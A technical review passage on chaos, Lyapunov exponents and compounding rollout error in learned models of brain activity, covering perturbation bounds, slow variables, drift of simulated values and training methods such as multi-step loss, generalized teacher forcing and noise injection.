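The rate $\lambda$ is a Lyapunov exponent. A system with $N$ variables has $N$ of them, because a difference can grow in one direction and shrink in another. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, defines them through the Jacobian, a matrix that contains the effect of a slight change in each variable now on every variable at the next step. Multiplying the Jacobians along a run of $m$ steps, each of duration $h$, gives the total stretching. If $\sigma_i(m)$ is the stretching factor in the $i$-th direction, then

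$$\lambda_i=\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{1}{mh}\log\sigma_i(m)$$

Almost every starting difference has a component in the fastest-growing direction, so it eventually grows at a rate set by the largest Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda_{\max}$. A positive $\lambda_{\max}$ is the usual sign of chaos. The Lyapunov time, $T_L=1/\lambda_{\max}$, is the time a small difference takes to grow by a factor of $e$.

Suppose a forecast starts with error $\delta_0$ and is useful until the error reaches $\Delta$. Setting $e^{t/T_L}\delta_0=\Delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the forecast horizon:

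$$t^{*}=T_L\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Because of the logarithm, making the starting measurement ten times as accurate extends the forecast by only 2.3 Lyapunov times, however accurate the measurement already was. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical Lyapunov times, with $\Delta$ equal to the normal size of the activity.

| Lyapunov time | Horizon from a 1% error | Horizon from a one-in-a-million error | Starting error that allows a one-hour forecast |
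|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.6 seconds | 14 seconds | about $10^{-1563}$ |
| 1 minute | 4.6 minutes | 14 minutes | about $10^{-26}$ |
| 10 minutes | 46 minutes | 2.3 hours | 0.25% |

Even with the ten-minute Lyapunov time, a year is more than 50,000 Lyapunov times long.

These figures assume a perfect model. A real model adds a new error $\varepsilon$ at every step, and each of those errors also grows. With three steps a second and a Lyapunov time of one second, the accumulated error is about 3.5 times what the first $\varepsilon$ alone would have become. This shortens the forecast by only about 1.3 Lyapunov times. Reducing the model's error at each step therefore lengthens the forecast logarithmically, just as reducing the error in the starting measurement does.

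The exponential formula holds only while the difference is small. Eventually the two runs are as far apart as states of the same system at two unrelated times, and the forecast then contains no information about the particular run.

### Whether brain activity is chaotic

Theorists have long modeled spontaneous activity in the cortex with a network that Sompolinsky and colleagues introduced in 1988, in which $N$ neurons have random connections of overall strength $g$. Activity dies away when $g<1$ and is chaotic when $g>1$. Clark derived the full set of Lyapunov exponents for large networks of this type and found that the number of unstable directions grows in proportion to $N$. The sum of the positive exponents, which estimates how much more information about the starting state a forecaster needs for each extra second of forecast, also grows in proportion to $N$. These results don't show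 that a real cortex behaves like a network with random connections.

The most direct evidence from a living brain comes from London, Roth and colleagues (2010), who recorded from the part of the rat cortex that processes touch from the whiskers in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*. They found that one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. They calculated that this amplification causes fluctuations of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in each neuron's membrane voltage that are unrelated to any stimulus. They concluded that the cortex probably encodes information in firing rates, because the timing of single spikes would be too unreliable.

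Lyapunov exponents describe how infinitesimal disturbances grow or shrink, but larger ones, such as an extra spike, can behave differently. In *Reservoirs of Stability*, Monteforte and Wolf (2011) studied a simple model of a cortical circuit in which infinitesimal disturbances die out. When they changed a single spike, the altered network diverged exponentially from the original, and within milliseconds the two were in unrelated states, although firing rates had hardly changed. They describe each stable path as surrounded by a narrow tube. Disturbances that stay inside the tube die out, and larger ones push the network into a neighboring tube that leads elsewhere. Researchers call this regime stable chaos, and *Stable chaos in fluctuation driven neural circuits* (2014) attributes it to nonlinear instabilities that outweigh the stable linear evolution. Stability against infinitesimal disturbances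 therefore gives little assurance that a learned model's errors will die out, because those errors are not infinitesimal and, according to Monteforte and Wolf, the tubes become vanishingly narrow as the network grows.

Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, found that whether a spiking network is chaotic can depend on how abruptly its neurons start their spikes. They simulated networks in which they could vary this abruptness while changing little else. As spikes became more abrupt, the largest Lyapunov exponent rose to a peak and then fell, and past a critical value the network became stable unless its excitatory connections were too strong. Between the peak and that value, the network was nearly stable for long periods, with short bursts of intense instability in a few neurons. They call this regime sparse chaos and argue that real cortical neurons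 fall within it. The same decline in chaos appeared in a model of a cortical column with 77,169 neurons and about 285 million synapses.

Throughout these changes, the firing rates, the irregularity of the spikes and the correlations between neurons stayed almost the same. A learned model could therefore reproduce all the usual statistics of a recording and still respond to disturbances quite differently from the brain. To check this, researchers have to disturb both the brain and the model.

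Solovey, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Regulated Dynamical Criticality in Human ECoG*, analyzed recordings from electrodes on the surface of the human brain, each of which sums the signals of about 100,000 neurons. They found activity patterns that drifted back and forth across the boundary between decaying and growing. Toker, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states*, similarly place slow waking activity near the boundary between regular and chaotic behavior, using recordings from rats, mice and people with tremor. Anesthesia and seizures moved the activity away from that boundary, though the effect of anesthesia in the human patients did not reach statistical significance (p = 0.065).

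Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues (2020), in *Is the brain macroscopically linear?*, challenge the assumption behind much of this work. They fitted linear and nonlinear models to fMRI from 700 people at rest and to recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 122 people. Linear models predicted the next moment of held-out data best. A linear system cannot be chaotic, because differences between its possible paths either die out, persist or grow forever. Nozari and colleagues accept that individual neurons are nonlinear, but show that averaging over many neurons and over time can cancel the nonlinearity, and that measurement noise and short recordings can hide it. Activity that looks linear with random noise at the scale of a brain region could therefore still come from chaotic activity in single neurons.

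The longest argument concerns electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity from the scalp. *Research on the relation of EEG signal chaos characteristics with high-level intelligence* (2010) reports positive Lyapunov exponents during five mental tasks and takes them as proof that brain activity is chaotic. A positive estimate doesn't prove chaos, because random noise also separates neighboring states and can produce one. Researchers guard against this by comparing the recording with scrambled copies of itself. *Comparative study of nonlinear properties of EEG signals of normal persons* (2009) found that a measure of complexity behaved much the same in healthy people's EEG and in shuffled copies, and concluded that the activity is random. *Heterogeneous correlate and potential diagnostic biomarker of tinnitus based on nonlinear dynamics* (2024) used a different scrambling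 method and found instead that the EEG was clearly not linear noise, but called it only possibly chaotic. *Surrogate Data Method Requires End-Matched Segmentation of Electroencephalographic Signals to Estimate Non-linearity* (2018), another paper on such tests, describes the question as open.

Better algorithms alone may not settle whether brain activity is chaotic. *Presence of a Chaotic Region at the Sleep-Wake Transition* (2016) reports that Lyapunov exponents are very difficult to compute from biological data, so its researchers used a simulated circuit, where they found chaos between the sleeping and waking states. *A Minimal Network of Brain Dynamics* (2025) finds chaos in a simplified brain network, mostly at connection strengths that the researchers consider unphysical, but also at some settings within the physical range. Neurons fire irregularly, but their average responses to a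 repeated stimulus are consistent, and *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* (2026) notes that pure chaos would destroy that consistency.

The best-supported view is that single spikes are highly sensitive to disturbance, while larger-scale activity is close to stable but very noisy. There is no trustworthy estimate of the Lyapunov time for a whole brain. Whether the brain is chaotic or stable with noise makes little difference to exact forecasting over hours. If it is chaotic, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. If it is stable with noise, the future noise is unpredictable, so the forecast of spontaneous activity fades toward an average. In either case, unrecorded neurons act like additional noise. A stimulus-driven rollout can better predict the activity that the stimulus evokes, but the rest will still diverge, even if the model is nearly perfect.

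### Aiming for the right long-run behavior

Researchers who model chaotic systems therefore aim for statistical accuracy instead. *Watch your neighbors* (2026), a paper on training such models, calls a model statistically accurate if averages computed along its runs agree with averages from the real system, even though the runs themselves do not match.

An attractor is the set of states that a system's runs settle toward from any ordinary starting state. The stationary distribution gives how often the system visits each state in the long run. In an ergodic system, all typical runs have the same long-run frequencies, even if their states differ at every moment. For a brain model, these frequencies would include the share of time asleep and how often anger follows an insult.

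These definitions fit people only loosely. People learn and age, and one accident can change the rest of a life, so a person's years are not repeated samples from a fixed distribution. The definitions fit better over a limited period, such as an ordinary month, when the person changes little.

A model with small errors at every step can still get the long-run statistics wrong. For some systems, a model run with small one-step errors provably stays close to a true run of the real system, a property called shadowing. *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) points out that this true run may be atypical. A thousand heads in a row is a possible sequence of fair coin tosses, but someone who learned about coins from that sequence would be badly wrong. The paper explains why training a model to match the system's Jacobians, which describe how it responds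 to small disturbances, as well as its next states can produce the right statistics. Recordings of an undisturbed brain show these responses only indirectly.

### One-step error and long-run error

Liu, Zanna and Bruna (2026), in *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations*, separate the two things that can go wrong. They consider a system with finitely many states. Row $M_i$ of its transition matrix contains the probabilities of each next state when the present state is $i$, and $\mu_i$ is the long-run share of time in state $i$. The learned model has its own matrix $\hat M$ and its own long-run shares $\hat\mu$. The one-step error is

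$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{cond}}=\sum_i\mu_i\,D(M_i\,\|\,\hat M_i)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. This is the average error of a single prediction from a real state, which is what teacher forcing trains and tests. The long-run error compares the distributions themselves:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{uncond}}=\tilde D(\mu\,\|\,\hat\mu)$$

A model can have a small one-step error and a large long-run error. Suppose a brain alternates between a settled state and an agitated state, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching in either direction at each step. At three steps a second, it stays in each state for about 56 minutes on average and spends half its time in each. A learned model has the correct chance of becoming agitated but gives a 3 in 10,000 chance of settling down again. If $D$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any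 event, the average one-step error is 0.0001. But the model is agitated a quarter of the time instead of half, so its long-run error is 0.25. An hour of recording would contain about one switch, too few to tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 3 in 10,000 chance.

One-step scores can also be high for trivial reasons. In the intracranial recordings of Nozari and colleagues, a rule that repeated the previous sample had a median accuracy of more than 97 percent because the samples were so close together in time. In a rollout, the same rule would produce a constant signal.

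Liu and colleagues argue that there is a trade-off between accurate one-step predictions and resistance to compounding error. A model that relies on the exact previous state predicts the next step best but is the most exposed to compounding error. Adding noise to the previous state during training reduces this reliance. With a little noise, the model learns to tolerate small errors in its input. With so much noise that the previous state is unrecognizable, the model draws each new state from the long-run distribution, which prevents drift but makes each state unrelated to the one before. Their own method adjusts the noise level during the run.

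Adding noise to hide small errors could make a brain model worse at capturing what distinguishes one person from another. Slowly changing information, such as a mood that lasts all afternoon, persists in a rollout only because each state depends a little on the one before, and the noise can hide this dependence too.

### Why slow mixing magnifies small errors

Rudolf, Smith and Quiroz (2024), in *Perturbations of Markov Chains*, prove a bound that relates the one-step error to the long-run error. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. Let $Q$ be the true chain and $K$ the learned one, and let $W$ be the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem has two conditions:

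$$W\big(Q(x,\cdot),Q(y,\cdot)\big)\le(1-\alpha)\,d(x,y),\qquad W\big(Q(x,\cdot),K(x,\cdot)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

The left-hand condition requires the true system to forget at least a fraction $\alpha$ of any difference $d(x,y)$ between two starting states at every step. Its memory is then about $1/\alpha$ steps long, and a system with a small $\alpha$ mixes slowly. The right-hand condition limits the model's one-step error to $\varepsilon$ in every state. If $p_n$ and $\tilde p_n$ are the true and learned distributions after $n$ steps, then

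$$W(p_n,\tilde p_n)\le(1-\alpha)^nW(p_0,\tilde p_0)+\varepsilon\min\{n,1/\alpha\}$$

and the two stationary distributions $\pi_Q$ and $\pi_K$ satisfy

$$W(\pi_Q,\pi_K)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

At each step, the old error is multiplied by $1-\alpha$, and the model adds at most $\varepsilon$ of new error. The total therefore stops growing once it reaches $\varepsilon/\alpha$, where each step removes as much error as the model can add. Unlike the classical $T^2\varepsilon$ bound for behavior cloning, this bound does not grow with the run length $T$.

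The level depends heavily on how long the system's memory lasts. At three steps a second, keeping $\varepsilon/\alpha$ below 0.01 requires a one-step error, measured in total variation, of at most 1 in 18,000 for a memory of a minute, about 1 in a million for an hour, and about 1 in 9.5 billion for a year. In the example of the settled and agitated states, $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.0002, so the bound is 1, which is uninformative because total variation cannot exceed 1. If the same brain had a 1 in 10 chance of switching states at each step and the model's one-step error stayed at 0.0002, the bound would be 0.001 and the actual long-run error only about 0.0005.

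These conditions are hard for a brain model to meet. The error limit must hold in every state, including states off the data manifold, where training does not constrain the error. A chaotic system without noise also violates the forgetting condition, because it moves neighboring states apart. Rudolf and colleagues note that the roles of $Q$ and $K$ can be swapped, so it is enough for the learned model to forget differences between states, which a designer can check or enforce without knowing the brain's dynamics. But a model that forgets much faster than the brain will have a large one-step error, so enforcing forgetting does not by itself make the model accurate.

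The ratio $\varepsilon/\alpha$ is also a worst case over all possible errors. *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (2014) explains that the stationary distribution of many chains is extremely sensitive to a few transition probabilities and hardly affected by the rest. In the brain, the sensitive ones are likely to be rare transitions between lasting conditions, such as the start of a depression or the recovery from it. A single badly estimated transition of this sort could distort years of simulated time, even if slight errors in predicting millions of ordinary moments did little harm.

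### A slow variable learned from one hour

Slow variables make this problem worse because short recordings also contain little information about them. Consider a single quantity $x$, such as how far a person's mood is from its usual level, which follows

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+\text{noise}$$

at three steps a second. Each step retains a fraction $a$ of the present deviation and adds a small random push. If the true $a$ is 0.9999, the system loses one ten-thousandth of a deviation per step, so its memory is 10,000 steps, or about 56 minutes. An hour of recording contains $n=10{,}800$ steps. The standard large-sample formula for the uncertainty of the estimate $\hat a$ gives

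$$\text{standard error}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1-a^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0002}{10{,}800}}\approx0.00014$$

An estimate of 1.0001 is about one and a half standard errors above the truth. The formula is rough when $a$ is this close to 1, because estimates are then too low more often than too high. An estimate of 1.0001 is therefore less likely than the formula implies, but still possible. The table compares what happens to a deviation of size 1 without further random pushes.

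| Learned $a$ | After an hour | After a day | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9997 | 0.04 | practically 0 | Recovers three times too fast |
| 0.9999 (true) | 0.34 | about $5\times10^{-12}$ | Recovers correctly |
| 1.0001 | 2.9 | about $1.8\times10^{11}$ | Grows without limit |

This error is very hard to detect from the one-step loss because it has so little effect within a third of a second. Setting $a$ to 1.0001 instead of 0.9999 raises the average squared error of the next-step prediction by about 0.02 percent.

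A real network would not reach $10^{11}$, because its outputs usually have limits and the linear equation describes only moderate deviations. More realistically, the mood would move to the edge of its possible range over a few hours and stay there. A brain model may have many slow variables, and a single one with an estimated $a$ above 1 is enough to cause this failure.

The standard error also shows how much recording a slow variable needs. Let the memory be $\tau=1/(1-a)$ steps. For $a$ near 1, the standard error is about $\sqrt{2/(\tau n)}$. To place the true value two standard errors below 1, the recording must satisfy

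$$\frac{1}{\tau}\ge2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\tau n}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge8\tau$$

The recording has to last about eight times as long as the memory. Taking more frames per second does not help, because $n$ and $\tau$ increase together. The two-hour zebrafish recording is long enough for memories of up to about 15 minutes, and a six-minute MEG session for memories of up to 45 seconds. A variable that takes a year to return to its usual level would need about eight years of recording.

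Pooling many sessions relaxes this limit, but only for properties the sessions share. If Csaky's 420 hours of MEG behaved like one long recording, they would be long enough to learn memories lasting about two days. For that to hold, everyone in the data would need the same $a$ and the same usual level, and the scanner would have to measure that level identically in every session. A model trained this way might learn how quickly people in general recover from a bad morning, but not what one person's normal state is.

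The calculation also assumes that the instrument records $x$ directly. But a model has to infer a variable like mood from fMRI or MEG signals, so the real requirements are higher.

### What this implies for values

Values are probably among the least certain parts of a brain model. If each value behaves like the variable $x$ with a memory of a year, no existing recording can show whether it returns to its usual level after a disturbance or moves steadily away. The perturbation bound also allows a tiny one-step error to produce a large long-run error. A simulated person might then behave normally for an afternoon but have different priorities by the end of the month, even though no single step looked wrong.

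The opposing argument starts with two ways a quantity can stay the same for years. It can have a long memory and few disturbances, or a short memory and a strong pull toward a fixed level. In the second case, for example, a person who acts dishonestly feels bad and returns to their usual standards within the day. The value is stable over decades, but the process that keeps it stable is fast, so an hour or a day of recording can contain many examples of that process.

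The textbook account of stability supports this. Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, describe how a small deviation $u$ from a resting point changes with time as

$$u(t)=u_0e^{tA}$$

When $A$ is negative, the deviation dies away and the resting point is stable. A strongly negative $A$ is also easy to learn. In the discrete example, $a=0.99$ corresponds to a memory of about 33 seconds. An hour of recording gives an estimate of $a$ with a standard error of about 0.0014, so the true value is more than seven standard errors below 1. The model would almost certainly learn that deviations die out, even if it didn't learn exactly how fast.

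A strong pull also limits the effect of other errors. If the model adds a constant error $b$ at every step, the resting point shifts by $b/(1-a)$. For $b=0.001$, the shift is 10 if $a=0.9999$ but only 0.1 if $a=0.99$, so the value with the stronger pull settles close to its correct resting point.

This protection has a limited range, which Tan and colleagues illustrate with the equation $\dot x=x(x+1)(x-1)$. It has a stable resting point at 0 and unstable ones at $-1$ and $1$, so a deviation of 0.9 shrinks back to 0 while one of 1.1 grows without limit. A recording in which $x$ stayed within 0.3 of 0 would show it reliably returning to 0, but would contain almost no information about where it stops returning. People's values may have similar limits, which they approach under threat, addiction or intense social pressure. Recordings of volunteers watching films would rarely include such situations,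 but a simulated person that ran for years would probably meet some of them.

The strong pull back to a person's usual standards must also appear in the data. A model can learn how someone recovers from a lapse in honesty only if the recording contains lapses, or something close enough to generalize from. Much of this pull may come from outside the brain, from friends who object or from the consequences of the person's actions. A model without a body receives none of these influences unless someone supplies them.

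Whether a model's values are likely to stay stable depends on how people's values hold steady, which the equations do not determine. If people return quickly to their priorities through their own activity, a model fitted to a few days of varied recording might learn to do the same. If their values drift freely but slowly, a model would need years of recording to reproduce that drift, and a shorter recording could not reliably distinguish a faithful model from one whose values slowly diverge.

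## Controlled experiments on systems whose dynamics are known

No brain recording is long enough to show whether a model's slow variables stay steady or drift. Researchers can check this in simpler systems by comparing a model's long rollout with what the system did. They can simulate a swirling fluid from its equations for as many steps as they like, or record a whole drive with instruments on a car. They can also run ablations, training two versions of a model that differ in one respect and comparing their rollouts.

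### One-step accuracy is a poor guide to a rollout

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Lateral Motion Prediction Model with Improved Response Fidelity*, modeled how a car moves sideways when the driver steers. They recorded 46 drives, nearly all lane changes, at 100 readings a second. A simple physical model predicts the car's response, and a neural network corrects that prediction. The rollout is stimulus-driven because the steering and forward speed come from the recording, while the model generates the sideways motion.

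Ye and colleagues trained a network on one-step prediction and saved copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. They picked checkpoints from the same training runs in two ways, by performance one step ahead and by performance over 100 steps of rollout. They then ran each checkpoint through a full 24-second drive, about 2,400 steps, without correcting it. The table gives typical (root-mean-square) errors, averaged over three training runs.

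| Training | Checkpoint chosen by | One-step error in sideways speed (m/s) | Rollout error in sideways speed (m/s) | Rollout error in position (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 step | 0.0117 | 0.3067 | 76.88 |
| One step | 100 steps | 0.0123 | 0.1842 | 6.12 |
| 100 steps | 100 steps | 0.0118 | 0.0259 | 2.76 |
| DeepDynamics, one step | 1 step | about 0.005 | 0.0302 | 35.54 |
| DeepDynamics, one step | 100 steps | about 0.005 | 0.0274 | 21.73 |
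| Physical model alone | none | not given | 0.2278 | 25.41 |

The checkpoint with the slightly lower one-step error had a position error more than 12 times that of the other checkpoint and three times that of the physical model without any network. DeepDynamics, an existing vehicle model that Ye and colleagues adapted to their car, had less than half the one-step error of the others, but its position error was still more than 20 meters.

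Some of the gap in position comes from errors in position and heading, which add up without changing later predictions because the network never receives either quantity as input. At 100 km/h, a heading that is wrong by 0.1 radians carries the car 2.8 meters sideways every second. The error in sideways speed, which does affect later predictions, differed between the two checkpoints by a factor of only 1.7. A one-step test misses both effects because a small constant bias is hard to see in a single step. The figures come from one drive, though the models trained on 100 steps also did better in six shorter test maneuvers.

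Fluids show the same pattern. In *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting*, Yang and Xue (2026) tested models on Kolmogorov flow, a standard two-dimensional fluid flow driven by a steady, wave-shaped force. Three established networks had lower errors than their own model, MeLISA, in the first few steps. But the three networks then quickly lost the flow's fine detail, and one could not finish a run of 320 frames.

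Franck and Li (2026), in *Fast Surrogate Modeling of Excitable and Oscillatory FitzHugh-Nagumo Dynamics*, modeled the FitzHugh-Nagumo equations, a simplified description of a neuron with one variable for voltage and one for recovery. A network that kept 32 spatial frequencies had slightly lower error than one that kept 16, but they chose the smaller network because it was more stable in rollouts.

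One-step accuracy does not reliably rank models by how well they perform in long rollouts, but higher accuracy often helps. In *Long-horizon prediction of three-dimensional wall-bounded turbulence* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the model with the best one-step predictions of turbulence near a wall also lasted longest, at about 150 steps compared with 20 to 50 for the other models.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, describe two ways that rollouts go wrong. Some networks gradually blur the small swirls in a fluid, and others keep the swirls sharp but move them to the wrong places. A test of sharpness alone would miss the second error. Dong and colleagues simulated a pair of vortices and placed a third one nearby or far away. The near vortex raised the steepest gradient in the flow by 45 percent. With the far one, the gradient fell by 29 percent, but the pair still changed course.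 They therefore built a network that processes nearby and distant influences separately, and report errors more than 88 percent lower than those of existing networks.

### Training on the model's own predictions

The most direct remedy is to make training resemble use. In scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, the training program replaces some of the recorded inputs with the model's own predictions. A multi-step loss goes further:

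1. Start the model from a recorded state.
2. Run it for $H$ steps on its own predictions.
3. Compare each predicted state with the recording.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the total error, taking into account how each early prediction affected all the later ones.

With $H=1$ this is ordinary one-step training. Ye and colleagues varied $H$ and kept everything else the same, including the rule for picking checkpoints. They tested the resulting models on six maneuvers of four to five seconds each.

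| Steps in training rollout | Error in sideways speed (m/s) | Error in position (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2496 | 0.934 |
| 5 | 0.1290 | 0.619 |
| 10 | 0.1283 | 0.602 |
| 20 | 0.0833 | 0.543 |
| 50 | 0.0448 | 0.543 |
| 100 | 0.0441 | 0.483 |
| 100, without a penalty on sideways speed | 0.1347 | 0.595 |

Most of the gain came by 50-step training rollouts. Long training rollouts are not sufficient, however (bottom row). The network predicts sideways acceleration and turning rate, and sideways speed is the running total of a difference between them. When Ye and colleagues stopped penalizing errors in sideways speed, its error tripled, even with 100-step training rollouts. Training on 100 steps did not reduce one-step accuracy (0.0118 in the earlier table).

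Multi-step training has a weakness that DAgger, which asks an expert about the learner's own states, does not share. After the model makes a mistake, the correct next state is the one the real system would reach from the mistaken state, but the loss compares the model's prediction with a recording in which the mistake never happened. The recording is still a reasonable target for a car that settles after each disturbance, because the model should return to the recorded path. In a chaotic system, the recorded path is only one of many possible continuations after a few Lyapunov times, so a squared-error loss trains the model to predict their average, which blurs its predictions. With a simulator, researchers could find the correct next state by restarting it from the mistaken state, but they cannot do this with a brain.

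An alternative that takes less compute is to predict several steps at once from recorded input. *When Do Autoregressive Sequence Models Forecast Physical Wavefields?* (Esmail, Russell and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 7.8 million simulated earthquakes. The network continues a seismogram, a record of ground motion, in tokens of about 8.4 seconds. The baseline version learned to predict the next token, and the other learned to predict the next four, with weights of 1, 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216 on their errors. Both versions saw only recorded history in training. Esmail and colleagues then ran each version for 240 seconds, about 28 tokens, on the same 10,000 test earthquakes.

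Esmail and colleagues counted a rollout as badly degraded if its correlation with the truth was below 0.5. This happened in 20.2 percent of the baseline's rollouts and 8.8 percent of the four-token model's. Additional losses that compare the predictions' frequency content and token-to-token changes with those of the real data lowered this to 7.9 percent. The gaps between versions were below 0.001 at each prediction distance taken separately, so the benefit appeared only in the rollout. They trained each version once, so the smaller differences could be partly due to chance in training.

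The baseline's errors were mainly in timing. Its waves kept a plausible shape and frequency but gradually drifted out of phase with the real ones, and in 21.3 percent of the rollouts part of the wave was inverted. Predicting four tokens cut this share to 9.5 percent. A loss that compares only the strength of each frequency cannot penalize inversion, because inverting a wave leaves those strengths unchanged. Tests of brain rollouts that measure the strength of the alpha rhythm cannot detect an inverted wave either.

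### Generalized teacher forcing

Long training rollouts become a problem when the system is chaotic. Adjusting the parameters requires calculating how a small change in an early prediction would affect the later ones, and in a chaotic system that effect grows exponentially. With three steps a second and a Lyapunov time of one second, a change at the start of a 100-step rollout grows by a factor of about $3\times10^{14}$. The adjustments become enormous and training breaks down. One-step training avoids this but never exposes the model to its own errors.

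In 2023 Hess, Monfared, Brenner and Durstewitz proposed a compromise, which they call generalized teacher forcing. Durstewitz's group reconstructs dynamical systems from measurements, including neural ones. At each training step, the program mixes the model's predicted state $\hat z_t$ with a state $\bar z_t$ that it infers from the recorded data, and the model makes its next prediction from the mixture:

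$$\tilde z_t=(1-\alpha)\,\hat z_t+\alpha\,\bar z_t,\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=f_\theta(\tilde z_t)$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary teacher forcing, and with $\alpha=0$ it is a free rollout. Any value between them lets the model's errors carry over into later steps, but at reduced strength. If the model can stretch a small difference by at most a factor $\sigma$ per step, the mixture reduces that to $(1-\alpha)\sigma$. Growth therefore stops when

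$$\alpha= 1-\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

In the example above, the stretching per step is $e^{1/3}\approx1.4$, so $\alpha\approx0.28$ is enough. The model then trains mostly on its own predictions, with some recorded data mixed in to keep the calculation stable. After training, $\alpha$ is zero and the model runs freely.

Hess and colleagues reported that models trained this way reproduced the long-run behavior of simulated chaotic systems better than several other methods did. But the mixture corrects a model only where recorded data exist. It keeps the training run close to the recorded path, so the model is trained to recover from small errors but rarely from large ones. It also doesn't solve the problem of learning a slow variable from a short recording, because a training run can't be longer than the data.

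### Adding noise to the input

Noise injection is a simpler method that makes a model rely less on the exact previous state. It adds random noise to the recorded state that the model takes as input, but the training target is still the true next state. The model therefore also learns to move states that lie just off the data manifold back toward it.

The slow variable from the section on chaos shows what this costs. It follows $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+\text{noise}$ with $a=0.9999$, so it has a memory of about 56 minutes at three steps a second. Let $V$ be the usual variance of $x$ and $s^2$ the variance of the added noise. A one-step model that sees only the noisy $x_t$ can't tell how much of it is real, so it learns a smaller value:

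$$a'=a\,\frac{V}{V+s^2}$$

If the added noise is 1 percent of the variable's usual size, $a'$ is 0.9998 and the memory falls to 28 minutes. With 10 percent, $a'$ is 0.99 and the memory is 33 seconds. By the same formula, if an unlucky recording gave an estimate of 1.0001, which makes the rollout grow without limit, adding 10 percent noise would lower it to about 0.990, which is stable. The noise therefore prevents runaway growth but makes the model forget. A model that sees many past steps can average out some of the noise, so it loses less memory than this.

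Liu and colleagues added increasing noise to the previous state of a Kolmogorov flow and had a network reconstruct the next state. Its reconstructions became less accurate and smoother as the noise increased. They also ran ACDM, an existing model that adds noise to the previous and next states together, for 15,000 steps. It remained stable, but the flow it produced was too smooth and had the wrong large-scale structure. As Liu and colleagues point out, the test was unfair to ACDM, because it needed so much computation that they had to run it with 200 noise-removal steps, while their own method was trained with 1,000.

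### Training on how the system changes over time

Other methods train the model on properties of long runs as well as on individual states. In 2023 Jiang and colleagues published a way to train networks to preserve the long-run statistics of a chaotic system. Their method computes summary statistics from a stretch of the model's output and a stretch of real data, and the loss increases with the distance between the two sets of statistics. The two stretches needn't match moment by moment, so this comparison doesn't penalize the model when chaos makes its trajectory diverge from the real one.

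Yang and Xue's model, MeLISA, applies a related idea to windows of six frames. Training replaces most of the frames after the first with noise, and the network learns to reconstruct the whole window in one pass. In a rollout, the network receives two frames and generates the next four, which supply the input for the next block. The noise differs each time, so the model produces a range of possible futures instead of their average.

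An extra loss compares changes over time. For each gap of $w$ frames, from one to five, it penalizes the difference between the real change $x_{t+w}-x_t$ and the generated one, with more weight on longer gaps. Yang and Xue justify this with an identity that holds for any process whose statistics don't change over time:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_{t+w}-x_t\rVert^2=2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Gamma(0)-\Gamma(w)\big)$$

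Here $\Gamma(w)$ is the covariance between states $w$ frames apart, and $\mathrm{tr}$ sums its diagonal entries. The typical size of a change therefore determines how fast the system's correlation with its past states decays. A model could get every frame roughly right and still have this correlation decay too quickly or too slowly, and this loss would penalize it.

Yang and Xue tested the extra loss by training one of their models, which has 58 million parameters, with and without it. Without it, the rollout on Kolmogorov flow gradually settled into something like the average flow. Removing the loss raised the error in the energy spectrum, which gives the share of energy in swirls of each size, from 0.54 to 1.46. It also raised the error in the rate of forgetting from 21 percent to 83 percent. The 21 percent is unstable, because the same model's error was about 9 percent in the main comparison,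 but the gap to 83 percent is much larger than that variation.

Yang and Xue also ran their models for 9,998 frames, 31 times the length of the simulations they trained on. All versions remained stable and produced plausible flow. The simulations end at frame 320, so they had no true flow to compare with after that. They know the equations, so they could have simulated the true flow for longer and compared the statistics, which would have been a stronger test. The run is good evidence that the outputs stay bounded and look right, but weak evidence that the late frames have the right statistics.

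Matching a recording's statistics also requires a recording long enough for those statistics to be representative. If a brain switches between a settled and an agitated state about once an hour and spends half its time in each overall, a one-hour recording might still contain 50 agitated minutes or none. A loss that matches that recording's statistics would train the model to treat its share of agitated time as typical of the person.

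### Correcting a rollout while it runs

The remaining methods leave training unchanged and correct the rollout as it runs. Chen and colleagues trained two copies of the same network on turbulence. The fine model advances one snapshot at a time, while the coarse model uses only every tenth snapshot and so covers the same time in far fewer predictions. After the first 50 steps, the program replaces the fine model's state every five steps with a weighted average of the two models' predictions. At the first correction, the fine model has taken its own output as input 45 times, while the coarse model has made only one prediction.

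The correction extended the stable run from about 150 steps to 300. Each step is about 0.2 percent of the turnover time of the largest eddies, so 300 steps cover only about 60 percent of one turnover. Chen and colleagues describe the correction as anchoring the fine model again, but it uses no new measurements, unlike re-anchoring a brain model by checking it against the living brain. Both copies also learn from the same recording, so the coarse one has no extra information about variables that change over timescales longer than the recording.

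The method of Liu and colleagues, the Self-refining Neural Surrogate, uses a second network to clean up each state:

1. A fast network, trained with a multi-step loss, proposes the next state.
2. The second network examines the current state and the proposal and estimates how noisy each one looks.
3. The program adds random noise to both, up to the estimated levels.
4. The second network removes the noise in small steps, first from the current state and then from the proposal.
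5. The cleaned proposal becomes the input for the next round.

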